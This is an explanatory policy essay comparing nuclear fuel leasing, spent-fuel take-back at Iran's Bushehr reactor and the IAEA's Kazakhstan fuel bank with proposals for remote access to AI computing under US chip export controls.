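# Nuclear fuel leasing, spent-fuel take-back and fuel banks as models for remote access to AI computing

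## Background: what fuel suppliers and chip suppliers hold back

Under a nuclear fuel lease, one country supplies another with fuel for a power reactor and takes the fuel back after use. A fuel bank is a reserve of uranium for countries whose normal supply has failed. Either one lets a customer run reactors without owning the plants that make reactor fuel. This matters because those plants can also make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan.

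Remote access to AI computing is broadly similar. A customer sends its work over a network to processors that somebody else owns and keeps, and receives the results. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful of these processors, and remote access is an obvious alternative to offer countries that cannot buy them freely. Nuclear supply arrangements are several decades older and include both successes and failures, so they are a natural source of guidance. How much guidance they give depends on what each kind of supplier hands over.

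### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Uranium-235, the lighter isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors, makes up 0.711% of it by weight (MIT, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work*, 2001). Most reactors need a higher share, and much of the nuclear fuel industry exists to provide it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) describes the steps from mining to enrichment. Mining companies dig the ore and concentrate it into a powder called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warm and can then be enriched in centrifuges. A centrifuge spins the gas very fast, so the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall and the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because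 each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, each passing its richer gas to the next. The U.S. Energy Information Administration puts the usual level for reactor fuel at 3 to 5% uranium-235, and anything below 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU).

A fabrication plant then makes the LEU into ceramic pellets, stacks them in rods and bundles the rods into assemblies for the reactor. A pellet the size of a fingertip holds as much energy as 1,780 pounds of coal, according to Rauf (2015). Rauf's history of the Kazakhstan reserve is also a good guide to fuel-cycle policy.

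After some years in the reactor the fuel is spent, and the operator moves it to a pool of water to cool. It is still mostly uranium-238, but some of that uranium has absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium, which the fresh fuel did not contain. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the uranium and plutonium. Some countries do this to make new fuel from what they recover, but the separated plutonium can also be used in a weapon.

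Enrichment and reprocessing are the two steps that can lead to a bomb. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4.5% can enrich it to 90% if the operator keeps feeding the product back through them. The other stages do not yield bomb material by themselves, because natural uranium cannot explode and the plutonium in spent fuel stays in intensely radioactive rods until somebody reprocesses them. A supplier who wants to sell the benefits of reactors without spreading the capacity to make weapons therefore has to hold back the enrichment plant and the spent fuel. Customers who receive finished fuel have no practical need for centrifuges, and returning the spent fuel to the supplier's country, known as take-back, removes the plutonium.

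Many countries depended on foreign enrichment long before anyone designed a fuel bank. In 2015, by Rauf's count, 30 countries ran 438 power reactors. Commercial enrichment took place in China, France, Russia and the United States and at Urenco's European and American plants. Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan and Pakistan had small facilities. More than half of the countries with reactors had no enrichment plant of their own.

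### How much work is in the fuel

Enrichment companies measure their product in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of separating the two kinds of uranium. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* explains that the SWU is not a unit of energy, since a centrifuge plant uses less energy per SWU than the older gaseous diffusion plants did.

The calculation follows three streams of uranium. Feed goes into the plant, enriched product comes out at one end, and depleted tails come out at the other. Since no uranium-235 disappears on the way, the concentrations fix the masses:

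feed = product × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in the product (P), the tails (T) and the feed (F). To get from masses to work, engineers use a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture approaches either pure form. The number of SWU is the product's mass in kilograms times its V, plus the same quantity for the tails, minus the same quantity for the feed.

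To make 1 kg of LEU containing 4.5% uranium-235, a plant that leaves 0.25% in the tails needs (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25), or about 9.2 kg, of natural uranium. The other 8.2 kg becomes tails.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.00 | 4.5% | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Tails | 8.22 | 0.25% | 5.96 | 48.98 |
| Feed | 9.22 | 0.711% | 4.87 | 44.89 |

The work is 2.78 + 48.98 − 44.89, or about 6.9 SWU. An operator with cheap uranium and expensive centrifuge time could leave more uranium-235 in the tails. At 0.30% tails, the same kilogram takes 10.2 kg of feed and only 6.2 SWU.

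On the first set of assumptions, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, a typical weapons grade, takes about 208 SWU. About 145 of these, or 70%, have already gone into the 21 kg of reactor-grade LEU from which a country could start, so supplying fuel carries some risk. The customer lacks the means to do the remaining 30%, for which it would have to turn the ceramic pellets back into gas and enrich the gas in centrifuges.

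### The nuclear bargain

The idea of supplying the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting the dangerous part goes back to *Atoms for Peace*, President Eisenhower's address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower, 1953). The American nuclear monopoly had ended by then, and Eisenhower expected nuclear knowledge to reach other countries eventually, "possibly all others". Rather than rely on secrecy, he proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles contribute some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank of fissionable material" against seizure and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, in particular, electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world".

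The scheme appealed to Eisenhower partly because it could start small, before the powers had agreed on a worldwide system of inspection. Recipients would get material, and he did not mention giving them the plants that produce it. But he also set no condition in the speech that countries give up weapons or enrichment to draw on the bank.

In the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, parties without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them (Article II). They also accept safeguards, the IAEA's accounting and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use (Article III). Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of every party "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", on equal terms and so long as the party respects the ban on weapons. Under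 the same article, all parties undertake to help with the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so promise to contribute to nuclear energy elsewhere, with particular regard for developing countries.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have disagreed about how far its right to peaceful nuclear energy extends to them. Article III does cover trade in equipment for producing fissionable material, on the condition that safeguards apply to the material.

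Safeguards can show that a country has diverted nothing so far, but they don't prevent it from leaving the treaty and keeping an enrichment plant it built lawfully. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It is therefore safer for suppliers if their customers never want an enrichment plant.

The fuel banks were based on roughly this idea. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a new approach to enrichment and plutonium separation. Rauf describes the aim as assuring countries of fuel and leaving their legal options open, while keeping new sensitive plants to a minimum. About twelve proposals followed within four years, ranging from government guarantees to international fuel-cycle centres. One of them led to the reserve in Kazakhstan.

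### Chips, training and weights

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. Running the model, or inference, means applying the finished weights to new inputs. Developers train and run models on AI chips, processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Training a leading model can take thousands of these chips, linked in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.

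AI models are built from data, algorithms and computing power, and computing power is the easiest of the three to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for controlling hardware on this difference. A chip's owner can refuse to let anyone else use it, but anyone with a copy of the data, algorithms or trained model can make more copies. Large clusters of chips are also conspicuous, and outsiders can measure their computing power fairly easily.

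Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90% of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Sastry and colleagues cite this range to show how much narrower the chip supply chain is.

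The same authors compare training to enrichment, but say where the comparison fails. Information about the design of nuclear weapons has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to produce. Running an AI model, however, takes much less computing power than training it, so anyone who obtains a copy of its weights has skipped the stage that a shortage of chips makes difficult. The authors find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. Unlike a fuel supplier, the owner of a data centre therefore has to protect a file as well as physical goods.

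### Why the United States controls chip exports

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls on advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), mainly targeted China. Exporters needed a licence to send the listed chips there, and officials would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

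The reasons for withholding chips were largely military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to improve autonomous military systems, and to refine the calculations behind hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons. One purpose of the restrictions was to slow work on nuclear warheads. The bureau also objected to the use of AI to monitor and track citizens.

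The licence requirement depended on the destination, regardless of the buyer. The bureau defended related limits on American help for Chinese chipmaking by arguing that China's policy of joining civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which products were for forbidden uses. Fuel suppliers have a milder version of this problem, because LEU at 4.5% has few uses outside reactors unless somebody enriches it further. The chips that train a translation system, however, can train a model for weapons research without alteration.

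Controls on China are partial. Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include safeguards on remote access and know-your-customer checks, in which the seller establishes who a customer is and who owns it.

By November 2026 the official reasoning had come to centre on AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the term that US rules now use for AI. Its stated concern is the training and running of advanced models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also extends the controls to some foreign data centres that rent out computing power, on the grounds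 that a company can do these things without possessing the chips. This weakens the case for remote access as the safe alternative to a sale, because computing time may be all that a customer needs to train a dangerous model, whereas a reactor's electricity gives the customer nothing to build a bomb with.

O'Keefe nevertheless thinks that something like Eisenhower's bargain could work for AI. Countries that regulate their most advanced systems and help to stop dangerous ones from spreading would receive a share of the benefits, such as subsidised access to models or computing capacity reserved for running them. He warns that sharing would defeat its own purpose if a recipient could break the agreement and keep the chips or the model weights, so the benefits must be worth having but secure against a partner who defects.

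Whether an arrangement can let a state use a technology without giving it the means to make the dangerous version depends on what the supplier keeps, what the customer can take away, who checks, and what happens when supply is cut.

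## Leasing fuel and taking it back: Russia's supply to Bushehr

Under a pure fuel lease, the supplier owns the fuel from the factory to final storage, and the customer pays only to use it. Russia sells Iran the fuel instead, but Iran must return it after use, so the effect should be the same. The arrangement covers the one working reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, on the Persian Gulf. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, built the reactor and makes its fuel.

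### From Siberia to the Gulf and back

The fuel comes from a factory in Novosibirsk. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran* (2008), the first load consisted of 163 assemblies for the core and 17 spares, with uranium enriched to between 1.6% and 3.62% uranium-235. Each assembly has 312 rods, so the core holds about 51,000.

IAEA inspectors verify the fresh fuel and seal it for the journey. At Bushehr the assemblies stay under seal until the operator loads them, according to *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The seals let inspectors see whether anyone has opened a container, though they cannot prevent it. Inspection is fairly simple at this stage because fuel assemblies are large and inspectors can count them one by one.

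An assembly typically spends three or four years in the reactor and then cools in the pool until it is safe to transport. One Russian official expected the cooling to take two years, while others told their American counterparts three to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*. The fuel would then travel in shielded casks to Zheleznogorsk, a closed city in Siberia. Digges (2005), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, describes the store there as the only one in Russia for spent fuel from this type of reactor. Russia could leave the fuel in storage or reprocess it.

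| Stage | Where the fuel is | Owner | Who pays | IAEA checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Novosibirsk | Russia | Iran, through the price | Inspectors verify and seal the fuel |
| Storage before use | Bushehr | Iran, after purchase | Iran | Seals remain until loading |
| Use | Reactor core | Iran | Iran | Inspections and operating data |
| Cooling | Pool at Bushehr | Iran | Iran | Cameras and inspections |
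| Return | Russian store or reprocessing plant | Russia | Disputed; terms confidential | Inspectors account for what leaves |

Many customers would welcome a supplier taking back their spent fuel. Kudrik (2003), in *Russia to buy back spent nuclear fuel burnt in Iranian reactor*, notes that countries buying fuel in the usual way must also store it safely after use, which is expensive. Britain and France reprocessed foreign customers' fuel but sent the waste back to them, whereas Russia was offering to keep it. Iran still resisted the return clause for more than two years.

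### A reactor contract without a return clause

The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two reactors at Bushehr in 1975 and stopped after the revolution of 1979. Iraqi aircraft later bombed the site. In January 1995 Russia contracted to complete the first reactor as a VVER-1000, a Russian design, for about $1 billion.

Iran insisted that the Russians use the structures and equipment already at Bushehr, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. The contractor passed about 47,000 old parts as fit for use, and found another 11,000 that seemed to work but had no manuals or specifications.

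Russia's nuclear ministry maintained that its work in Iran carried no risk of spreading weapons. But Bellona reported that Greenpeace obtained an internal government document in June 2002 showing that the ministry had no agreement with Iran about the spent fuel. The United States had long wanted Russia to abandon the reactor. That July, American officials said they would stop objecting in public if Russia reduced the risks, for instance by requiring Iran to return the fuel.

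By December 2002 the Russian minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, had a draft agreement. Interfax's *Russia, Iran seal contract on nuclear fuel supplies for Bushehr plant* says it opened with Russia's promise to supply the fuel and Iran's promise to return it. Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* reported at the time that Russia was refusing to send any fuel until the two governments had agreed on the return of the spent fuel. Rumyantsev hoped to sign within a month, but the agreement was not signed for 26 months.

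The dispute was about money and arose because Iran was buying the fuel. In April 2003 Rumyantsev accepted Iran's argument that it owned the fuel it had paid for, so Russia would have to pay to get it back. Kudrik found this odd, since Russia's leasing scheme should have left the customer grateful to be rid of the fuel. He suspected either that the ministry had drafted the contracts badly or that Iran had seen how weak Russia's position was. Russia had already assured the Americans that the fuel would not stay in Iran, so it could hardly refuse Iran's terms.

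Rumyantsev and Iran's vice-president, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, finally signed the agreement at Bushehr on 27 February 2005. Russia would supply fuel for ten years, and Iran would send it back after use. Accounts differ on who would pay for the return. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran would pay, and that the return would take place in about ten years. Digges, writing on the day of the signing, reported that the two sides still disagreed about who should pay. They kept the costs and the timetable confidential. In a true lease, Russia would have kept ownership of the fuel, so Iran could not have sold it back.

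The United States dropped its opposition to the reactor in 2005 because of the clause, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*.

### Fuel ready in 2005, delivered in 2007

The Novosibirsk factory had the first load of fuel ready by April 2005. Russia expected the reactor to start in late 2006 and planned to deliver the fuel about six months before that. In September 2006 Russia and Iran agreed on a new schedule, with delivery by March 2007 and start-up that September, but they missed those dates as well.

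In 2006, Russian officials blamed technical problems for the delays. Aghazadeh agreed that there were some, but also complained that the Russian contractor was incompetent. Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* reported that American and European officials thought Russia was slowing the work to put pressure on Iran over enrichment. In 2007, the Russians said instead that Iran was behind with its payments, and the Iranians said that Russia was giving in to Western pressure, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia delivers nuclear fuel to Iranian reactor*.

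These explanations are compatible. Fitting a Russian reactor into a bomb-damaged, German-designed building was difficult enough to cause delays by itself. But an American official had already said in February 2005 that Russia would not finish the plant until Iran met its international obligations, and the delays of 2006 coincided with efforts at the UN Security Council to restrain Iran's enrichment. Russia never publicly linked the delays to the enrichment dispute, and it had little need to because Iran could infer a link itself.

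The first shipment arrived on 16 December 2007, three days after the Russian contractor announced an agreed schedule for completing the plant. Seven more had arrived by 28 January 2008. Iran gave additional written guarantees that it would use the fuel only at Bushehr. The Russian foreign ministry said Iran would now not need its own enrichment plant in the medium term. Aghazadeh responded by calling for 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, which then had 3,000.

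If Russia withheld the fuel to put pressure on Iran, the pressure was mild, because an earlier delivery would not have produced electricity any sooner. The first load sat in Russia for 32 months, then in Iran for another 32 months before the reactor was ready for it. Russia's main leverage over Iran was its control of construction, which a supplier of fuel alone would not have had.

### Start-up and refuelling

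Engineers began loading the fuel on 21 August 2010 and had to remove it all a few months later. A pump from the 1970s had failed, and they feared it had shed metal particles into the cooling water. Iranian officials were calling Russia an "unreliable partner", and The Moscow Times (2011) quoted a member of an Iranian parliamentary inquiry who accused the Russians of repeatedly breaking promises.

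The reactor finally started on 8 May 2011 and began supplying the grid that September. In October 2012 the operator unexpectedly moved the fuel from the reactor to the pool, apparently because of more metal fragments. Some governments worried about what Iran was doing with the fuel. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that IAEA inspectors visited on 6 and 7 November and confirmed that the assemblies were in the pool. This shows how safeguards can settle such a question by letting inspectors check in person.

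Iran took over the plant gradually. A joint Russian-Iranian company was originally supposed to run it at first, but Rosatom said in 2011 that Iranian law allowed only a national company to do so. The Iranian operating company hired Russian specialists instead, and in May 2012 a Russian nuclear executive said that no Iranians were working as operators at Bushehr. Russia handed the reactor over in September 2013. By May 2026 Iran was running it without a permanent Russian presence, according to TASS's *Rosatom to fulfill all obligations to supply spare parts, fuel for Bushehr*.

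Iran still depends on Russia for fuel. *Russia's TVEL 'Ready' To Supply Fresh Nuclear Fuel To Iran's Bushehr* (Mitev, 2015) reported that TVEL, Rosatom's fuel subsidiary, sent 30 tonnes for the first refuelling in 2011 and was ready to send more in August 2015, a month after Iran's nuclear agreement with the major powers. TVEL signed a further contract for reserve fuel in 2017 and planned to supply a newer type of fuel assembly from 2020.

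Enriching its own uranium did not free Iran from this dependence, because the uranium still had to be made into fuel assemblies. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) judged that Iran would be unable to make assemblies for this type of reactor for the foreseeable future. In November 2014 Iran and Russia agreed on eight more reactors, with Russia fuelling them for life and taking back the spent fuel. Iran also tried to reduce its dependence by signing a memorandum with Russia about making some of the fuel or its components in Iran.

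### How much plutonium a year's fuel contains

The amount of plutonium in spent fuel depends mainly on how much heat the reactor has produced. Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, uses an average of 0.25 g of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. (A megawatt-day is the output of a one-megawatt source over 24 hours.) Bushehr produces 6 to 7 terawatt-hours of electricity in a good year, according to the World Nuclear Association, and a reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. For 6.5 terawatt-hours, or 6.5 million megawatt-hours, the calculation is:

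6,500,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 271,000 megawatt-days of electricity

271,000 × 3 = 813,000 megawatt-days of heat

813,000 × 0.25 g ≈ 203 kg of plutonium

Sokolski assumes that Iran would need 10 kg for a bomb, so a good year's operation leaves enough plutonium for about 20.

The average over the plant's life is lower, because the reactor has produced only as much heat as it would in about seven years at full power. Using IAEA data on that output, Sokolski estimates that the plant's 210 tonnes of spent fuel contain about 2,100 kg of plutonium, or 1%. His estimate allows for the first load of fuel, which was less enriched, came out early and contained more plutonium per unit of heat produced.

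Even if Russia took the fuel back on time, some plutonium would remain in Iran, because the fuel has to cool first. If Bushehr produced 200 kg of plutonium a year and each batch left after three years, the cooling pool would always hold about 600 kg. With five years of cooling it would hold 1,000 kg, enough for 100 bombs on Sokolski's assumption. Take-back limits how much a customer could seize by breaking the agreement, but the limit is high. In 2003 John Bolton, then a senior official at the US State Department, warned that Iran could run the reactor for five or six years, leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build more than 80 weapons. His estimate assumed that Iran had a reprocessing plant.

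### The spent fuel is still in Iran

In April 2015 a Rosatom spokesman said "all worries were gone" once Russia and Iran had signed the 2005 protocol on returning the fuel, according to TASS's *Returning spent nuclear fuel to Russia from Iran envisaged in agreements*. That July, Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the major powers in which it stated its intention to ship out all spent fuel and committed not to reprocess any for 15 years.

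There is no public record of any spent fuel going back. In March 2026 Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, said that Bushehr held 210 tons of spent fuel and 72 tons of other nuclear fuel (Lyrchikova, Reuters). Gorchakov (2026), in *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War*, estimates that a reactor of this type would have discharged about 210 tons since 2011, and concludes that the fuel has accumulated despite the agreement. Sokolski also says that the Russians never removed any. Gorchakov's estimate is too rough to rule out one small shipment, but regular returns would have left far less in the pool.

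The need for cooling no longer explains this. Even if the fuel needs five years to cool, everything that left the reactor before 2021 was ready to travel by the start of 2026. Sokolski's explanation, in an interview for Alhurra's *Beyond Natanz*, is that the assemblies are heavy, difficult to handle and expensive to move. A shortage of reprocessing capacity in Russia is a less convincing reason. The Mayak plant in the Urals has a nominal capacity of 400 tonnes a year and has historically reprocessed 110 to 130, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Spent fuel reprocessing at Mayak in 2024* (2025). Bushehr would add about 20 tonnes in a good year, and Russia could store the fuel without reprocessing it.

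The unsettled question of payment probably matters too. Neither government gains much from a shipment. Iran did not want to give the fuel up for nothing, and Russia had already secured American acceptance of the reactor when it signed the return clause, years before any fuel was due. Sokolski proposes that Saudi Arabia or another Gulf state pay to send each batch to Russia after three years of cooling. The Gulf states at least have a reason to want the fuel gone, because an accident at Bushehr could affect them.

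For now, the obstacles to a plutonium bomb are inspection and Iran's lack of a known reprocessing plant. Inspection has weakened because Iran cut back its cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Gorchakov notes that Iran still allowed some access to Bushehr, but when Sokolski wrote in April 2026, inspectors had not been there since August 2025. Even in normal times, Sokolski says, the plant's cameras record for 90 days before the IAEA can see the footage. The agency had asked to receive images almost as soon as they were taken, and Iran had refused.

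Sokolski thinks that three months is long enough to remove the fuel and make a bomb from it. He relies partly on a 1977 study of a small, simple reprocessing plant by an American government watchdog. The plant would take up to six months to build. After ten days of operation, it could separate enough plutonium for one bomb, and then the same amount every day. Gorchakov considers this route very unlikely, because reprocessing is complex and plutonium from power reactors is poorly suited to weapons. The Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi also argues that people exaggerate the danger (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

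Sokolski has a good answer on the quality of the plutonium, since the US Energy Department concluded in the 1990s that all plutonium from power reactors is usable in weapons, even if some is better than the rest. His timetable is more doubtful because it works only if Iran can secretly build the reprocessing plant before it touches the fuel. Removing spent fuel with nowhere to process it would raise the alarm for no benefit. Sokolski concedes that nobody knows whether Iran has all the facilities it would need.

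### The Russian staff leave and return

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Rosatom, which was building two more reactors at Bushehr, began evacuating staff the same day. It had 639 people there on 3 March and about 320 by the end of the month. More than 200 of them were due to leave in early April, with up to 50 volunteers staying to look after the construction site, according to The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). By then Iran had reported several strikes on or near the site. A fragment from the fourth killed one of the plant's security staff (UN News, 2026).

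The working reactor kept running as the Russians left. In May, Likhachev said their departure had not affected it and promised that Rosatom would keep supplying fuel and spare parts. His account is believable, because Iranians now operate the plant and a reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings. A customer can therefore get through a fairly long break in supply. A fuel supplier who wants to apply pressure has to wait, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut off a remote customer within minutes.

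The first five specialists returned in August, after a ceasefire, bringing the number of Russians on site to 25, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). By 11 October there were 135, some of them to service the working reactor, according to Sputnik's *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran* (2026). In November Likhachev planned to increase the number to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026). He has said that a full return depends on a final peace agreement between Iran and the United States.

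The war also showed the danger of leaving the spent fuel at Bushehr. Discussions of take-back usually concern weapons, but a missile strike on the 210 tonnes of spent fuel beside the working reactor could also endanger the region. Gorchakov considers Bushehr the most dangerous site in Iran for this reason.

### What the arrangement achieved

Bushehr has produced electricity since 2011 with no public evidence that Iran has diverted any of its fuel, so the arrangement has worked so far in one important respect. Take-back has contributed little to this, because Russia hasn't taken back any spent fuel. The IAEA has monitored the fuel, Iran has no known plant for reprocessing it, and Iran would risk losing the Russian fuel assemblies it still needs if it took the plutonium.

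The arrangement also did not affect Iran's other route to a bomb, which was enriching its own uranium. Iran had centrifuges at Natanz and later at Fordow, and kept enriching for reasons that the Russian fuel supply did not address. By June 2025 it had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons with further enrichment, according to Scientific American. None of this uranium came from Bushehr. The spent fuel there contains material for many more bombs, but the enriched uranium was much closer to usable form, and the United States and Israel bombed the enrichment plants.

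The project may even have helped Iran's weapons effort indirectly. American officials had warned that building the reactor would give Iran expertise and equipment with military uses. Sokolski says Iran used the project as cover for buying nuclear technology abroad. A supplier can account for every fuel assembly and still lose track of what its customer learns or buys. With AI, the supplier can lose control more directly, because the closest equivalent to spent fuel is a set of trained weights, which a customer can copy.

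### Soviet take-back and the Turkish alternative

Take-back has worked better elsewhere. The Soviet Union supplied fuel for the reactors it built in Eastern Europe and Finland, and routinely took it back after use. Its Eastern European customers were allies under its influence and had no similar dispute with it over who owned the fuel. Finland, outside the Soviet bloc, sent spent fuel from its Loviisa plant to Mayak until 1996. It stopped because a change in Finnish law required the country to dispose of its nuclear waste at home. A customer can leave a take-back scheme for legitimate reasons, and its spent fuel then stays in the country.

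After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia charged countries for taking back their spent fuel, and by 2003 Ukraine owed it $9 million for shipments to Zheleznogorsk. In 2006 the head of Rosatom said that Russia was still accepting a limited amount of foreign spent fuel, mostly from Ukraine and Bulgaria (Bellona, 2006). These countries were paying Russia to take the fuel, whereas Iran had wanted Russia to pay for its spent fuel.

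At Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, Russia is trying a different arrangement called build-own-operate. A company controlled by Rosatom is building four reactors, which it will own and run, and it will sell the electricity. Turkey gets a power station without buying the reactors or the fuel, so it has no ownership claim to the spent fuel. This avoids the argument that delayed the Bushehr agreement. Returning the fuel to Russia still requires arrangements for transport and storage, and Turkey could seize the plant in a crisis because it is on Turkish soil.

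Build-own-operate also ties up a great deal of the supplier's money. Iran itself is paying for the second and third reactors at Bushehr, without Russian loans, according to Gorchakov. At Akkuyu, Russia's own investment is at risk. Likhachev hoped at the start of 2026 to bring the first reactor into operation that year, but acknowledged that sanctions had caused difficulties for the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom hopes for four foreign unit start-ups in 2026*. Owning the plant gives Russia more control over the fuel than it has at Bushehr. It also gives Turkey some leverage, because Russia can recover its investment only by keeping the reactors running and selling the power.

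## Fuel banks: how a guaranteed reserve of uranium works

A country that buys all its reactor fuel abroad can lose its supply for political reasons unrelated to its reactors. The supplier's government may quarrel with it or give in to pressure from a third country, as Iran accused Russia of doing in 2007. The country could protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, but suppliers want to avoid that. A fuel bank instead provides a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) that the country can buy when nobody else will sell to it.

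The IAEA has owned a guaranteed reserve of uranium since 2019. Russia and the United States keep their own reserves, and Britain devised a guarantee that doesn't involve a reserve.

### Ninety tonnes in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's reserve, the LEU Bank, is in a purpose-built store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, a city in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says the bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. It is stored as a solid in 60 steel cylinders.

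About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves roughly 61 tonnes of uranium. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, the size of Bushehr, needs about that much for one full core or three reloads, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The commercial market provides more than 380 reloads a year, by Rauf's count, so the bank holds less than 1% of a year's supply. It could supply a country with one or two reactors, but it would soon be empty if a major exporter cut off several customers at once.

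Reactors differ in the enrichment they need, and even a single new core contains fuel at several enrichment levels. In 2015 Rauf outlined a mix for the bank with more than half of the LEU at 4.95% uranium-235, most of the rest at 3.2% and a few tonnes at 1.6%. The mix was meant to provide at least one reload for every reactor design on the market.

Someone with centrifuges could also enrich the stock further for use in weapons. If it were all enriched to 4.5% to begin with, it could be turned into about 2.9 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, so control of the building matters. Kazakhstan leases the store to the IAEA for one euro a year and is responsible for its safety and security, but the uranium is under the IAEA's jurisdiction. The plant's technicians need the agency's permission to enter, except in an emergency.

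### From a failed delivery to a fuel shipment

Suppose that a supplier cancels a country's fuel contract for political reasons. The country cannot go straight to the bank, because the IAEA sells only as a last resort. The IAEA requires that:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant;
- the country cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or in any other way;
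- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which covers all its nuclear material;
- the IAEA's latest safeguards report found that it had diverted no declared material;
- the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, has no safeguards issue about the country under consideration.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria. He keeps the Board informed but does not need its vote. This protects the customer, because the governments that cut off its supply may well have seats on the Board.

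The Board can still affect the outcome through the last criterion, because a safeguards issue that is only under consideration can make a country ineligible before the Board has found any violation. Horner notes in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that India could not buy from the bank because it keeps some of its reactors outside safeguards. According to Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, safeguards violations made Iran ineligible for the similar Russian reserve in 2010.

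A successful applicant signs a supply agreement and pays in advance. The price is the full cost of replacing the uranium, so the bank can restock after each sale without asking donors for more money. A customer buying during a shortage would therefore pay shortage prices, so the bank protects customers against a supplier's refusal to sell but not against high fuel prices.

Under the agreement, the customer may use the LEU only to make fuel for the power plant that has lost its supply. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the spent fuel or pass either to another country unless the IAEA agrees. Safeguards continue to apply to the uranium and to any plutonium that forms in it. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls. But they do not include take-back, so the spent fuel stays with the customer.

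The customer takes ownership of the uranium at the Ulba plant and becomes responsible for transport and liable for accidents. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the cylinders have to leave by train through Russia or China. The IAEA has transit agreements with both. Under the Russian agreement, Rosatom agrees to carry the uranium safely and on time, and Russia promises not to interfere with it. But Russia is also a major fuel supplier, and a customer it had cut off might not want to rely on Russian railways.

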